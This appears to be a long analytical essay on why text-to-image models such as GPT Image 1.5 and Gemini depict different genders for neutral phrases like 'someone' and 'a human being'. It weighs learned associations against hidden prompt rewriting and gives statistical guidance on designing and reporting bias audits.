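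Another possibility is that "a human being" suggests an older figure and that the models were trained on more images of older men than of older women. Results from CLIP give this some support, because it matches the word "person" to older men more often than to older women. When Wolfe and Caliskan ranked "a photo of a person" against captions that named an age, the plain caption came first for 47.4% of the men in their fifties but only 25.3% of the women. The gap was much smaller for people in their twenties and thirties.

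In GPT's pictures, average age rose with the male share. But the averages are consistent with men of about 34 and women of about 27 under every phrase, so the phrase itself doesn't seem to set the age. Gemini's results fit the idea even less well, because "a human being" produced its youngest figures and its highest share of men. DeepFace estimates age poorly, which weakens both arguments.

A user could test whether age causes the difference by stating the age in the prompt. If it does, "a 30-year-old human being" and "someone who is 30" should produce more similar shares of men than the original phrases do. The second wording is clumsier, which could also affect the results, so it would be better to test several versions of each.

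Prompt rewriting could also produce gender differences that look like a learned association. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) measures how much more detail a rewriter adds for some cultures than for an unspecified one. A rewriter could similarly treat "someone" and "a human being" differently.

### What the hypothesis predicts

If the hypothesis is right, women should make up a larger share of the people pictured with captions that contain "someone" than of those pictured with captions that contain "a human being". The difference could be much smaller than the 350-fold difference in odds that Balestri found in GPT, because later training can exaggerate a small difference. Researchers could test this with the LAION-400M labels, which Girrbach and colleagues provide on request. They would first have to exclude captions in which the phrase doesn't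 refer to the person in the picture, such as "a gift for someone special", which may accompany a picture of a model wearing a necklace.

No published study seems to have made this count for Balestri's four phrases. Such a count would apply only to models trained on similar captions, which may not include GPT or Gemini.

In the text encoder, "someone" should score closer to "woman" than "a human being" does. To test this fairly, a researcher could calculate the scores for about a dozen person terms and write down the predicted order before generating any pictures. A better test would be to remove the part of the vector for "someone" that points from "man" towards "woman", then generate pictures from the same random noise with and without the change. If the share of women fell to the level for "a human being", that part of the vector was responsible, and if the share stayed the same, the cause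 would lie elsewhere in the vector. Nobody appears to have published either test for these phrases.

If the words' gender associations stay the same in new sentences, then in a scene where GPT Image 1.5 would draw equal numbers of men and women for "a person", it should draw about 18% men for "someone" and 99% for "a human being". A much smaller difference would be evidence that the associations change with the sentence.

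Researchers have partly checked this prediction, though not in GPT. The study of 3,217 scenes found only small average differences in its five open-weight models. This is evidence against a strong, stable association for "someone" in those models, although averages could hide one. The study didn't include "a human being", the phrase with the most extreme result in GPT.

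## Whether hidden text added to the prompt could explain the shift

GPT Image 1.5 could draw mostly women for "someone" even if its image generator didn't associate that word with either gender. A language model might have first expanded "someone" into "a young woman", and almost any generator would then draw a woman.

The language model that rewrites the prompt would presumably have learned from text which gender to add, so this explanation also involves a learned association. But the gender would enter during rewriting, before the prompt reaches the image model. A company can change the rewriter's instructions without retraining the image model, and the effect should disappear for a user who bypasses the rewriter.

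### How a small lean in the text could become a large one in the pictures

Suppose a rewriter always describes the person as a man or a woman, and the image model always follows that description. The rewriter gives "man" a probability of 55% after "a human being" and 45% after "someone". How often the pictures show a man then depends on the rewriter's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a language model favours its most likely words. The model divides the log-odds by the temperature, so a temperature of 0.1 multiplies them by ten.

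| Temperature | Men for "a human being" | Men for "someone" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0 (always the likelier word) | 100% | 0% |

A rewriter may also leave the gender open in some of its texts. If *q* is the share of rewritten prompts that state a gender, *m* the share of those that say "man", and *d* the image model's male share for the rest, then:

male share = *q* × *m* + (1 − *q*) × *d*

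Hidden rewriting could produce GPT's results if the image model drew 99% men whenever the text didn't state a gender. The rewriter could match the result for "someone" by writing "woman" in about 72% of requests and stating no gender in the others. It could match the result for "a human being" by never stating a gender.

### Removing the system prompt from open-weight models

Park and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment, which compared six open-weight generators. Four of them (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1 Kontext) use older kinds of text encoder. The other two, SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image, use a language model to process the prompt together with a system prompt.

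The researchers used 1,024 prompts in four equal groups. The first consisted of job titles, such as "a botanist". The second added a trait such as age or ethnicity, and the third added an activity as well. For the fourth, a separate language model expanded the job titles into long descriptions. Each generator made ten images per prompt, and a vision-language model labelled the main person's gender, age, ethnicity and body type.

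The bias score measures how far the labels for each prompt are from an even split. For two genders, it comes to:

score = average of |2 × male share − 1|

The score is 0 if every prompt gives equal numbers of men and women, and 1 if every prompt gives only one gender. With ten images per prompt, even a generator equally likely to produce a man or a woman would score about 0.25 by chance. Like Friedrich and colleagues' measure, the score doesn't distinguish a skew toward men from a skew toward women.

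SANA and Qwen-Image generally had the highest scores, but the ranking depended on the labeller. With GPT-4o as the labeller, FLUX.1 Kontext scored 0.886 and SANA 0.859. The six models also differ in their training data and in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence that the language model causes the shift.

Removing the system prompt is a much better test because the rest of the generator stays the same. The table shows the scores across all four groups of prompts. The researchers propose FairPro as a remedy.

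| System prompt | SANA: gender | SANA: four traits | Qwen-Image: gender | Qwen-Image: four traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.906 | 0.876 | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| None | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.917 | 0.890 |
| FairPro | 0.771 | 0.790 | 0.816 | 0.844 |

Removing the hidden text hardly changed the scores, and SANA's gender score even rose slightly. Park and colleagues call system prompts "a primary driver" of bias, but these results don't support that claim for the images, although opposite changes in individual jobs could have cancelled each other out.

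The system prompt had a clearer effect on the language model's word probabilities. For each of 256 jobs, the researchers gave the model five pairs of sentences, such as "He is a farmer" and "She is a farmer", in both orders and asked which sentence sounded more natural. Without the system prompt, 27% of the jobs that had leaned male became neutral, as did 36% of those that had leaned female. The gender associations in the text embeddings also weakened. Yet the images stayed almost as one-sided as before, so a change in the language model's probabilities is not enough to predict a change in the images.

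The researchers also had SANA's language model write a description for each prompt. SANA's system prompt has instructions to include details such as colours, shapes and textures, but it never mentions gender. Even so, all ten descriptions for "a farmer" contained male words, and all ten images showed men. Across the job titles, the gender leaning of the descriptions matched that of the images 64% of the time. This fell to 55% for prompts with a trait and 53% for those with an activity too.

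That is only modest evidence that the written description determines the picture. SANA normally passes the language model's internal numbers to the image-making part, which never receives the description itself. A stereotype about farmers could also affect the description and the picture separately.

The expanded job titles show more directly how rewriting a prompt can add a gender. The language model that wrote them turned "a credit analyst" into "a young woman in her late twenties" and gave a cab driver "his weathered face". With a second labelling model, SANA's gender score rose from 0.899 for plain job titles to 0.941 for expanded ones. Qwen-Image's rose from 0.904 to 0.963.

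The design of the test may explain part of that rise. All ten images for a job used the same expanded prompt, so a single mention of "woman" could make all ten female and raise that job's score to 1. A product that rewrites the prompt for each image might produce a mixture.

FairPro has the language model consider which stereotypes a user's prompt might invite and then write a new system prompt that avoids them. For "an accountant", the new instruction was to show people of various genders, ages and backgrounds. If we count only men and women, SANA's gender score went from the equivalent of a 95–5 split to about 89–11, and Qwen-Image's from 96–4 to 91–9. The splits are still far from even, but the change shows that a system prompt can affect the gender of the people in the pictures.

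The details of the instruction matter too. One variant asked the language model for a fair system prompt without showing it the user's words or asking it to think about stereotypes. For job titles, this slightly *raised* the average score for the four traits, from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA and from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image.

Because FairPro writes a new system prompt for each request, it could also make the images sensitive to wording. If the language model wrote a strong request for diversity after "a human being" but a weak one after "someone", that difference alone could change the people shown. Park and colleagues tested job titles rather than person terms, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

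### OpenAI's rewriting for diversity

OpenAI has used prompt rewriting to influence the gender of the people in its images. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT wrote the prompts for DALL·E 3 and added details when a user's request was vague. The people in images from an early trial were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to make it describe more diverse people.

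Several versions of the system were scored on how well the rewritten prompts met OpenAI's guidelines. The new instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and having a second language model revise the prompt again raised it to as much as 77.1. The scores are only meaningful relative to each other. OpenAI launched with the new instructions alone, partly because the second model would have slowed the system. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that weren't supposed to have any.

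Microsoft offered DALL·E 3 through its Azure cloud service, and its *Learn how to work with the DALL-E models* also presented prompt rewriting as a way to reduce bias.

*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) compared DALL·E 3 with SDXL, Stable Cascade and Meta's Emu on 30 prompts, mostly job titles. DALL·E 3 drew more women than men for 28 of them. Women made up 78% of its chief executives, while SDXL and Stable Cascade drew only men for that job.

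DALL·E 3's responses included the rewritten prompts. One rewrite turned "A Doctor" into a description of a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. When the researchers added an instruction not to modify the prompt, they still got a rewritten version, this time describing a Middle Eastern man in his 40s.

Hammad and Sowah suggest that prompt rewriting may explain why DALL·E 3 drew so many women. It could well have contributed, but they give examples and don't count how many rewritten prompts said "woman". DALL·E 3 also drew mostly women in OpenAI's early trial, before the tuning for diversity. However, Hammad and Sowah cite an earlier study of medical professions in which only 29.7% of DALL·E 3's figures were women, so its female majority may have depended on the prompts or the date.

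### Whether rewriting applied to the four-phrase test

Balestri used GPT Image 1.5 through Azure rather than through OpenAI's own service. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI image generation models*, Azure customers can send a prompt directly to the image model or use the Responses API, in which a language model handles the request. On OpenAI's own service, only the Responses API returns a revised prompt for GPT image models.

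Azure probably did not rewrite prompts on the direct route. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* states that the feature isn't available for models whose deployments return no revised prompt. Microsoft's sample response for GPT Image 1.5 contains image data but no revised prompt.

Balestri doesn't state which route the experiment used. The direct route seems more likely, since OpenAI's *Image generation* recommends it for making a single image from one prompt. The paper also doesn't mention revised prompts, which the Responses API should have returned if the experiment had used it. If Balestri did use the direct route, the prompt rewriting that the companies document can't explain the result for "someone".

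OpenAI could still have added hidden instructions to the prompt or expanded it in a way not visible through Azure. Microsoft's explanation covers only the feature Microsoft built for DALL·E 3.

The pictures make it very unlikely that a rewriter was adding a range of ethnicities to the prompts, as DALL·E 3's did when it described doctors as South Asian or Middle Eastern. DeepFace classified only 50 of GPT's 1,600 figures as anything other than white. If even one rewritten prompt in ten had asked for someone who wasn't white, there should have been about 160 such figures. DeepFace makes many mistakes about race, but it would have had to misclassify about two-thirds of those figures as white. A rewriter that specified gender but not race would still fit the results.

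It is less clear whether hidden text could explain the shift in Gemini. Google documents a prompt rewriter for Imagen, but this doesn't show that Google also rewrote prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Gemini models are also language models, so one could in principle narrow the prompt to "a young woman" internally, without producing any revised text that a user could inspect.

### Diversity tuning as an explanation for Gemini's women

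Gemini drew women in 94% of its pictures. Balestri suggests that Google may have over-corrected for a male bias in the training data, and that GPT's male majority may reflect the uncurated web more closely. Balestri doesn't test either idea.

Google's history gives the first idea some support. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after a backlash over pictures of Black men as Nazis, as Hammad and Sowah recount. That system apparently added diversity even where it made no sense. But Balestri ran the four-phrase test almost two years later, on a different system.

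Gemini's pictures show almost no racial diversity, which counts against the idea that hidden text explains the shift. Google may have dropped its adjustments for race after the 2024 backlash and kept those for gender, but nobody has shown that it did.

A female default can also arise without instructions to diversify people. DALL·E 3 drew mostly young white women before OpenAI added such instructions, and Gemini's figures fit the same description, with an average apparent age of 26.5. The comparison is imperfect because the images from OpenAI's trial partly reflected what users asked for.

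OpenAI had also changed how it filtered its training data. Its filters for sexual imagery had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, so it loosened the broad filters and relied more on specific ones. OpenAI reports that this reduced the model's bias against generating women. Google could have made a similar change, or trained Gemini on pictures that people rated as attractive. Either could lead Gemini to generate more women, even if Google made no attempt to make the people more diverse.

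Balestri's explanation for GPT also has problems. In LAION-400M, men made up only about 55% of the people whose gender was apparent, far below GPT's 99% for "a human being". GPT therefore wasn't just reproducing the overall mix of men and women on the web, though pictures captioned with "a human being" might show far more men than the collection as a whole.

Neither idea explains the effect of wording, since a general push towards one gender would apply to every phrase.

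### Tests that would separate the two accounts

The easiest test is to request a few hundred pictures for each phrase through the Responses API and save the revised prompt with each picture. If rewriting causes the difference, the revised prompts for "someone" should mention women much more often than those for "a human being". Among the revised prompts that leave gender open, the male share of pictures should be about the same for both phrases. The researcher would also have to check for details such as a beard or a floral dress, which can suggest a gender without naming it.

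Even if OpenAI has shut down GPT Image 1.5 as planned, Azure may retire it on a different date. Azure removed DALL·E 3 in March 2026, for example, and OpenAI removed it in May. On a newer model, the researcher would first need to check that "someone" and "a human being" still lead to a different mix of genders in the images.

A second test is to send the same phrases directly to the image model, which avoids the documented rewriting. If the difference between the phrases disappears, the rewriting caused it. If it remains, the cause could be a learned association or some hidden processing that also applies to direct requests.

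Asking the rewriter to leave the prompt alone is less reliable. An older Microsoft page, *What is prompt transformation?*, suggested adding a sentence telling DALL·E 3's rewriter to use the prompt "AS-IS". But a similar request failed for Hammad and Sowah, and the extra sentence could itself affect the picture.

Open-weight models allow a cleaner version of this test. Researchers could run the four phrases through SANA and Qwen-Image with and without the system prompt, using the same random noise each time. They could do the same with FLUX.2, whose prompt expansion is optional. They should compare the log-odds that the image shows a man for "someone" and "a human being", rather than the bias score, and see whether the gap shrinks without the added text.

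The most informative test would swap the person terms. Suppose a rewriter turns "someone" into "someone by a rainy window, in a soft grey jumper". The researcher would replace "someone" with "a human being", leave the rest alone, and send both versions directly to the image model. They would then do the reverse with texts written for "a human being". If either the added text or the person term were entirely responsible for GPT's results, the male shares should look roughly like this:

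| Person term | Added text written for | Male share if the added text matters | Male share if the person term matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| someone | someone | 28% | 28% |
| a human being | someone | 28% | 99% |
| someone | a human being | 99% | 28% |
| a human being | a human being | 99% | 99% |

Results between these extremes would suggest that both matter, or that the added details weaken the effect of the person term. Making one picture from each of 100 rewritten prompts would be better than making 100 pictures from one, because a single prompt that happens to mention a beard could determine the gender of every figure.

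## How to audit a generator when wording changes the answer

Suppose three auditors each generate 400 images with GPT Image 1.5 from a single phrase, and get the same counts as Balestri. The first asks for "a human being", finds 99% men and reports that the model hardly ever draws women. The second asks for "a person", finds 64% men and reports a moderate lean towards men. The third asks for "someone" and reports that the model mostly draws women. All three use neutral prompts, and their margins of error are at most 5 percentage points. Their reports conflict because each auditor treats the result for one phrase as the model's default.

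With Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the same three auditors would all have reported a large majority of women. But an auditor can't tell whether a model's results depend on the wording until they have tried several phrases.

### Averaging over the phrases

The obvious remedy is to test several phrases and pool the results. Balestri's four phrases produced 1,130 men in GPT's 1,600 images, or 70.6%. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives:

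1.96 × √(0.706 × 0.294 / 1,600) = 0.022, or about 2 points

None of the four phrases gave a male share within 6 points of 70.6%, so the apparent precision is misleading. The formula treats every image as an independent draw with the same chance of showing a man, but that chance depended on the phrase.

To say something about neutral phrases in general, an auditor has to treat the phrases as the sample, and there are only four of them. Their male shares (99.25%, 92%, 63.75% and 27.5%) have a standard deviation of 32.6 points. The margin is then:

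3.18 × 32.6 / √4 = 52 points

The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.18 because four values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The interval runs from 19% to 122%.

A male share of 122% is impossible. The formula assumes that the average varies symmetrically around its true value, as in a bell curve, and does not account for the limits at 0% and 100%. This rarely matters with many phrases, but with four such different ones the upper end of the range goes above 100%. Doing the calculation in log-odds and converting back gives a range of 9% to 99.7%, centred on 85%. That range is possible, but it describes a typical phrase rather than the average share, and it depends heavily on the three women in the pictures of "a human being".

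Neither margin is fully right. The 2-point margin covers only how much the average would change if someone repeated the test with the same four phrases. It is slightly too wide even for that, because the design fixes the number of images per phrase, which makes the exact figure 1.8 points. The 52-point margin would be roughly right if Balestri had drawn the phrases at random from a long list, but Balestri picked them by hand. Hand-picked phrases may differ from one another more or less than the rest of the list would, and no formula can correct for that.

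Users also don't type every phrase equally often. If 80% of them wrote "a person", 10% wrote "someone" and 5% wrote each of the other two, about 63% of the figures they received would be men. If 80% wrote "someone" and 10% wrote "a person", it would be 38%. An auditor who wants to know what the public sees needs those frequencies, and presumably only the companies have them.

A conclusion can sometimes hold despite the wide margin. Gemini's pooled result is 6.3% men, with a margin of about 1 point from the images and 10 points from the phrases. The second margin gives an interval from −4% to 17%. The negative values are impossible, but all the others mean a large majority of women.

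### More images or more phrases

An auditor with a fixed budget can make many images of a few phrases or a few images of many phrases. For *k* phrases with *m* images each, the uncertainty in the average male share is:

variance = *B*² / *k* + *W*² / (*k* × *m*)

*B* is the standard deviation of the true male shares across phrases, and *W*² is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each phrase's male share. In GPT's results, *B* is about 0.325 and *W*² about 0.128, so the first term is roughly 330 times the second. Even with infinitely many images of the same four phrases, the margin would still be 52 points.

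With a fixed total number of images, the second term doesn't change, and the first can be reduced only by using more phrases. The table shows the results expected from 1,600 images if other phrases varied as much as these four. The last column is for a phrase that yields equal numbers of men and women.

| Phrases | Images per phrase | Margin for the average | Margin for one phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
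| 4 | 400 | 52 points | 5 points |
| 16 | 100 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 40 | 40 | 11 points | 15 points |
| 160 | 10 | 5 points | 31 points |

Using more phrases improves the average but makes the result for each phrase less precise. An auditor who wants to know whether "someone" differs from "a person" should choose a row near the top of the table.

A person has to write and check each phrase, which adds to the cost of the audit. If one phrase costs as much as *r* images, making (*W* / *B*) × √*r* images per phrase reaches a given precision for the average at the lowest cost. With *r* = 100, that is about 11 images per phrase for GPT, and about 100 for a generator near an even split whose phrases differ by only about 5 points.

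English doesn't have 160 bare person terms, though. A reasonable list might contain a dozen, so the auditor can test all of them. The choice of phrases then adds no sampling error, as long as the conclusion is only about that list. A larger audit could combine terms with scenes. Eight terms in 20 scenes, with 10 images of each combination, also make 1,600 images. Each term gets 200 of them, and the auditor can compare the terms within each scene.

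*Newer Is Not Fairer* recommends at least three to five phrasings, which is enough to notice a strong wording effect but not to estimate an average precisely. The paper gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for each occupation, based on 100 images. Treating its five templates as the sample, instead of the images, gives a typical margin of about 17 points for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

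### When one image per prompt is enough

In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight generators on a benchmark of 47,040 prompts, with eight images per prompt. They report a "0.97% variance" between scores from one image per prompt and scores from all eight. This presumably means the scores differed by about 1%, but the paper gives no further detail.

Such stability is plausible for an average over a large benchmark. With one image from each of 1,000 prompts, the margin of error for the overall male share is at most about 3 points, because random variation between images mostly averages out. For a single phrase, one image gives a male share of either 0% or 100%. Even eight images from GPT for "a person" would leave a margin of 33 points.

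The dataset may also repeat its prompts. The published percentages for "an attractive person" all correspond to whole numbers out of 320, which would match eight images for each of 40 entries. If the benchmark includes that prompt 40 times, generating one image per entry would still produce 40 images from the same wording.

An audit that uses only one image per prompt can also miss opposite skews. A generator that draws only men for half the prompts and only women for the rest would produce about 50% men overall, just like one that is balanced on every prompt. Twenty images per prompt would show the difference.

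*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* reports that, on a set of occupation prompts written by people, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 53% men and a version retrained to reduce bias produced 49%. The researchers attribute the first figure to opposite skews that cancelled out, and the second to real balance on prompts of that kind.

### Choosing the wordings

A good paraphrase changes the words without changing which pictures would satisfy the request. "Somebody" is a safe substitute for "someone" because any picture that fits one fits the other.

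*Exposing Blindspots* (2025), mainly a study of cultural bias, shows how easily paraphrases can break this rule. The researchers tested 12 occupations with "strictly gender-neutral prompts". They started from "a photograph of a person" plus the occupation and had a language model write ten neutral paraphrases. The published examples are for fashion models. One is "A close-up of a model with minimalist makeup", and others add jewelry, a high-fashion outfit or a vintage car.

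None of these prompts states a gender, but they give the generator makeup and jewelry to draw, which it may well associate with women. The pictures of models were heavily female and might have been just as female with plain wording, but these prompts can't show how much of the skew came from the occupation. None of the ten prompts uses the word "person", either. The researchers made only ten images per occupation with each generator, so each paraphrase probably got a single picture.

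Someone who didn't write the paraphrases can catch this problem by comparing each one with the original and marking any added object, clothing, place, mood or action. The reviewer should not remove a phrase just because people associate it with one gender. If "someone" makes readers think of a woman, that association is part of what the audit is meant to measure.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* used a related check on its prompts, which cover race, religion and other traits as well as gender. Four language models classified each prompt as neutral, asking for a stereotype or asking for its opposite. Given one prompt at a time, they labelled 74% to 89% of the neutral prompts correctly. This check is useful for finding prompts that reveal a trait, but a prompt that mentions "minimalist makeup" might still pass.

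The number of people in the picture should also stay the same. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (Entezami, Lan and Endres, 2026) tested GPT Image 2 on 25 prompts based on topics from university courses, with ten images per prompt. Pictures of one person showed 125 men and 9 women, while pictures of groups showed 240 men and 212 women. The topics also differed (for example, debugging for one person and an agile team for a group), so the number of people may not explain the whole gap. Still, an audit that mixed "a person" with "people" could report a fairly even average for a model that nearly always draws a lone software engineer as a man.

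Naming another trait, such as ethnicity, can also shift gender. Luo and colleagues found that SDXL Turbo drew 51% women for "tennis player" but 22% when the prompt specified a South Asian player. An auditor who adds ethnicities to vary the prompts is therefore no longer measuring the default for the original phrase.

Auditors should choose the wordings before they see any pictures. *IMPLICIT-Bench* selected its scenes after seeing pictures, because its purpose was to study scenes with stereotyped defaults. It started with 4,705 scenes and kept the 1,831 whose neutral prompts produced pictures in Qwen-Image that at least one of two automated judges rated as stereotyped. Under one judge, this selection raised the average stereotype score from 1.62 to 3.39 out of 5.

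Some of that rise was luck. When the researchers made new images for 300 of the kept scenes, only 61% leaned towards the stereotype again, compared with 9% of 300 rejected scenes. The selection found real skews, but the kept scenes' scores don't represent neutral prompts in general. An auditor who tried 20 person terms and published only the four with the most dramatic results, without disclosing the selection, would create the same problem.

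### Searching for skewed prompts

Picking prompts for their skew is useful when the aim is to find weaknesses and not to estimate a default. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* automates this. A language model writes a prompt one token at a time, with instructions not to mention gender. After each token, the software scores the candidates and keeps the ten best:

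score = log(probability of the wording) + λ × log(probability of the target gender)

The first term favours natural sentences. The second comes from a classifier that reads the image generator's internal numbers while it is partway through generating ten trial images. A larger λ gives more weight to gender. With the standard settings, each prompt takes about 2.4 minutes on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip.

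The researchers compared the search with two simpler methods. In the first, the language model just wrote prompts for pictures of people. In the second, it was also told to bias the picture subtly towards one gender. The table shows the share of people of the target gender, with the best search setting in each case.

| Generator | Target | Ordinary prompts | Language model told to bias | Search |
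|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | men | 69% | 85% | 91% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | women | 27% | 46% | 66% |
| SDXL | men | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| SDXL | women | 25% | 50% | 83% |
| Flux | men | 55% | 81% | 68% |
| Flux | women | 42% | 68% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | men | 51% | 79% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | women | 31% | 47% | 36% |

The search worked best on the two older models, particularly at finding prompts that led to women. On the two newer models, telling the language model to be biased worked better than the search. This may be because the researchers could generate only one trial image per candidate for the newer models, which makes the classifier's estimate much noisier.

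Some of the prompts also revealed the person's gender. The researchers removed those with pronouns, gendered names and similar cues, including up to 36% of the prompts for SDXL. But their published examples still include a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being" and an engineer in a red dress with a pearl, so an auditor would have to read every prompt before using it.

The search needs access to the generator's internal numbers, so outsiders can't run it on GPT Image or Gemini. They can use the simpler method, which requires only a language model. With either method, auditors should retest the prompts by generating new images and keep the results separate from the estimate of the default. A prompt that yields 95% men shows that the generator can be that one-sided, but not that users often write such prompts.

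To audit person terms, researchers could instead search for scenes in which "someone" and "a human being" produce the most different shares of men. This would help determine whether the large study of scenes found only small average effects because opposite shifts cancelled out.

### Checking the labels

In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared seven labelling tools on 6,000 images from three open-weight generators. Two people first labelled every image. They couldn't assign a gender to about 12% of them, usually because the picture showed several people, no people or no visible face.

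All seven tools were less accurate on women than on men. The last two columns below show the tools' error rates applied to two hypothetical sets of pictures, one with 50% men and one with 10% men.

| Tool | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly | Measured share if 50% are men | Measured share if 10% are men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97% | 90% | 54% | 19% |
| CLIP-Prob | 100% | 94% | 53% | 15% |
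| CLIP-Uncertain | 96% | 37% | 80% | 66% |
| BLIP-2 | 99% | 88% | 55% | 20% |
| Face++ | 98% | 77% | 61% | 30% |
| MiVOLO | 99% | 81% | 59% | 27% |
| FairFace | 99% | 88% | 55% | 20% |

Every tool would overstate the number of men, and the error grows when most of the people are women. If a change of phrase lowered the true male share from 50% to 10%, a fall of 40 points, FairFace would show a fall of 35 points and Face++ a fall of 31.

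An accurate classifier can still mismeasure bias. CLIP-Prob is a version of CLIP that discards any image it can't label with at least 90% confidence. It had the best accuracy of the seven classifiers, but it discarded 81% of the images that people could label easily. As a result, it overstated one generator's bias score by 27%.

Lyu and colleagues then built their own tool. It discards pictures that have no clear face or in which a second person appears more than half as large as the main one. It then crops each remaining picture to the main person and uses CLIP to label the person's gender. The tool's bias scores were within about 1% of those from human labels. They developed and tested it on the same 6,000 images, so it may be less accurate on other images.

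A classifier's accuracy depends on the pictures. CLIP got gender right in 95% of cases in Lyu and colleagues' test, but only 87% in a test of 1,000 images by Luo and colleagues. FairFace scored 96% in Lyu and colleagues' test and 99% in the 40,000-image test where DeepFace was wrong about a fifth of the time. Lyu and colleagues did not test DeepFace, which Balestri used.

An auditor should check a sample of pictures by hand for every phrase, including both apparent men and apparent women. If the auditor finds no mistakes in 100 pictures, the true error rate is probably below about 3%. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used a much smaller check, in which one author looked at 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48. That result is consistent with a true accuracy from 86% to 99%. The 50 images also had to cover four generators and 20 occupations, so the check could easily miss frequent errors in one occupation,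 such as nursing.

The way an audit handles unclear images can affect its result more than outright mistakes do. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, two automated judges classified the same images from neutral prompts as showing the stereotype, its opposite or neither. One labeled 52.5% of them as stereotypical and the other 37.0%. They gave opposite labels to only 0.8% of images, but the second judge used the label "neither" much more often. If we leave out the "neither" labels, the stereotype accounts for about 91% of the rest under both judges. Without the number of unclear images for each phrase, readers can't tell whether two audits disagree about the people shown or about when to call an image unclear.

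### Pairs of images from the same noise

With an open-weight model, an auditor can start two images from the same random noise and change only the phrase. *Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) did this with "man" and "woman", using 50 pairs for each of 20 occupations in four generators. The images more often showed men doing the work and women posing for the camera.

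The same method would suit person terms, although the researchers didn't use it that way. Suppose an auditor makes 100 pairs of images, and "a person" gives 60 men while "someone" gives 50. If the images were unrelated, the margin of error for that 10-point difference would be about 14 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But if only 14 pairs changed gender, 12 from a man to a woman and 2 the other way, the margin is about 7 points and the difference is probably real.

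Pairing helps only if the starting noise influences the person's gender. If it had no influence, about 50 of the 100 pairs would differ in gender and the margin would still be 14 points. The number of pairs that change is therefore worth reporting separately.

A control comparison is useful too. Chakraborty and colleagues compared independent pictures of the same gender to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. For person terms, an auditor could also add a full stop to the prompt and keep the noise the same. If the full stop changes the gender nearly as often as replacing "a person" with "someone" does, many of the changes from that replacement have little to do with the meaning of the words.

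Their results also suggest a way to find out when during generation the phrase takes effect. They used a prompt for one gender in the first steps, then switched to a prompt for the other. In three of the four generators, only 50% to 81% of the finished images showed the gender in the second prompt. An auditor could begin with "someone" and switch to "a human being". If the share of men stayed close to the share for "someone" alone, the first few steps would have largely determined the person's gender.

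Reusing the same noise can make averages less reliable. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used the same 20 seeds for every prompt, so each model's 2,000 images came from only 20 starting points. If a seed tends to produce men, it may do so for many occupations at once. The paper's margin of about 2 points for each model is calculated as if the images were independent, so it may be too narrow. A better design uses the same seeds for the phrases being compared and new seeds for each scene.

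### Repeating the audit on new versions

An audit of one version is weak evidence about the next. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that the male share across 20 occupations was 77% in both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, 81% in SDXL and 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Although the newest model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, had the lowest male share overall, its occupations were still an average of 29 points from an even split, the same as in version 1.5.

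A change in the overall male share doesn't reveal whether each prompt has become more balanced, because occupations can move in different directions. The share of men among teachers fell from at least 76% in the earlier models to 45%, while the share among pilots rose from at most 88% to 98%. DeepFace's labels make the individual figures uncertain, but the general point is sound.

Even a faster version of the same model needs its own test. Luo and colleagues gave SDXL a score of 89.3 on a scale where higher means less biased. Three faster versions, which need fewer steps, scored between 85.8 and 87.8. These scores combine gender, race and age, so they don't show how much gender bias changed.

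In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, the recent commercial model GPT Image 2 matched the neutral prompts in 99.6% of its images, compared with 77.9% for Stable Diffusion 3, yet its images were slightly more stereotyped. Better prompt following evidently doesn't remove a default, because a neutral prompt contains no instruction about the trait. The study tested only one model each from OpenAI and Google, so it can't show whether either company's defaults have changed over time.

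To measure change, an auditor needs to run some of the same phrases on every version, with the same labeller. The auditor should also add new phrases each time, because a developer may have tuned the model on familiar ones. For example, the retrained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 49% men for prompts like those used in its retraining, but 59% for prompts that a language model wrote and 76% for those that the automated search found.

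### What to report

An audit should give the exact text of every prompt and, for each one, the number of requests, usable images, apparent men, apparent women and unclear figures. Readers can use these counts to calculate log-odds or apply their own weights to the phrases. An audit that reports an average across phrases should always give the range too. A fair summary of Balestri's result would be "70.6% men on average across four phrases, ranging from 27.5% to 99.2%".

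The number of failed requests matters because the missing pictures might have shown a different gender mix. If 21% of requests fail, as with Nano Banana 2 in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, and 60% of the remaining pictures show men, the share of men could be anywhere from 47% to 68% if every request had produced a picture.

With many phrases, a standard deviation describes the spread better than the range, which tends to grow as the list gets longer. The auditor should first subtract the part that comes from chance:

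spread due to wording = √(observed variance − average of *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*)

In Balestri's test of GPT, which used 400 images per phrase, this correction lowers the standard deviation only from 32.6 to 32.5 points. It matters much more with 20 images per phrase.

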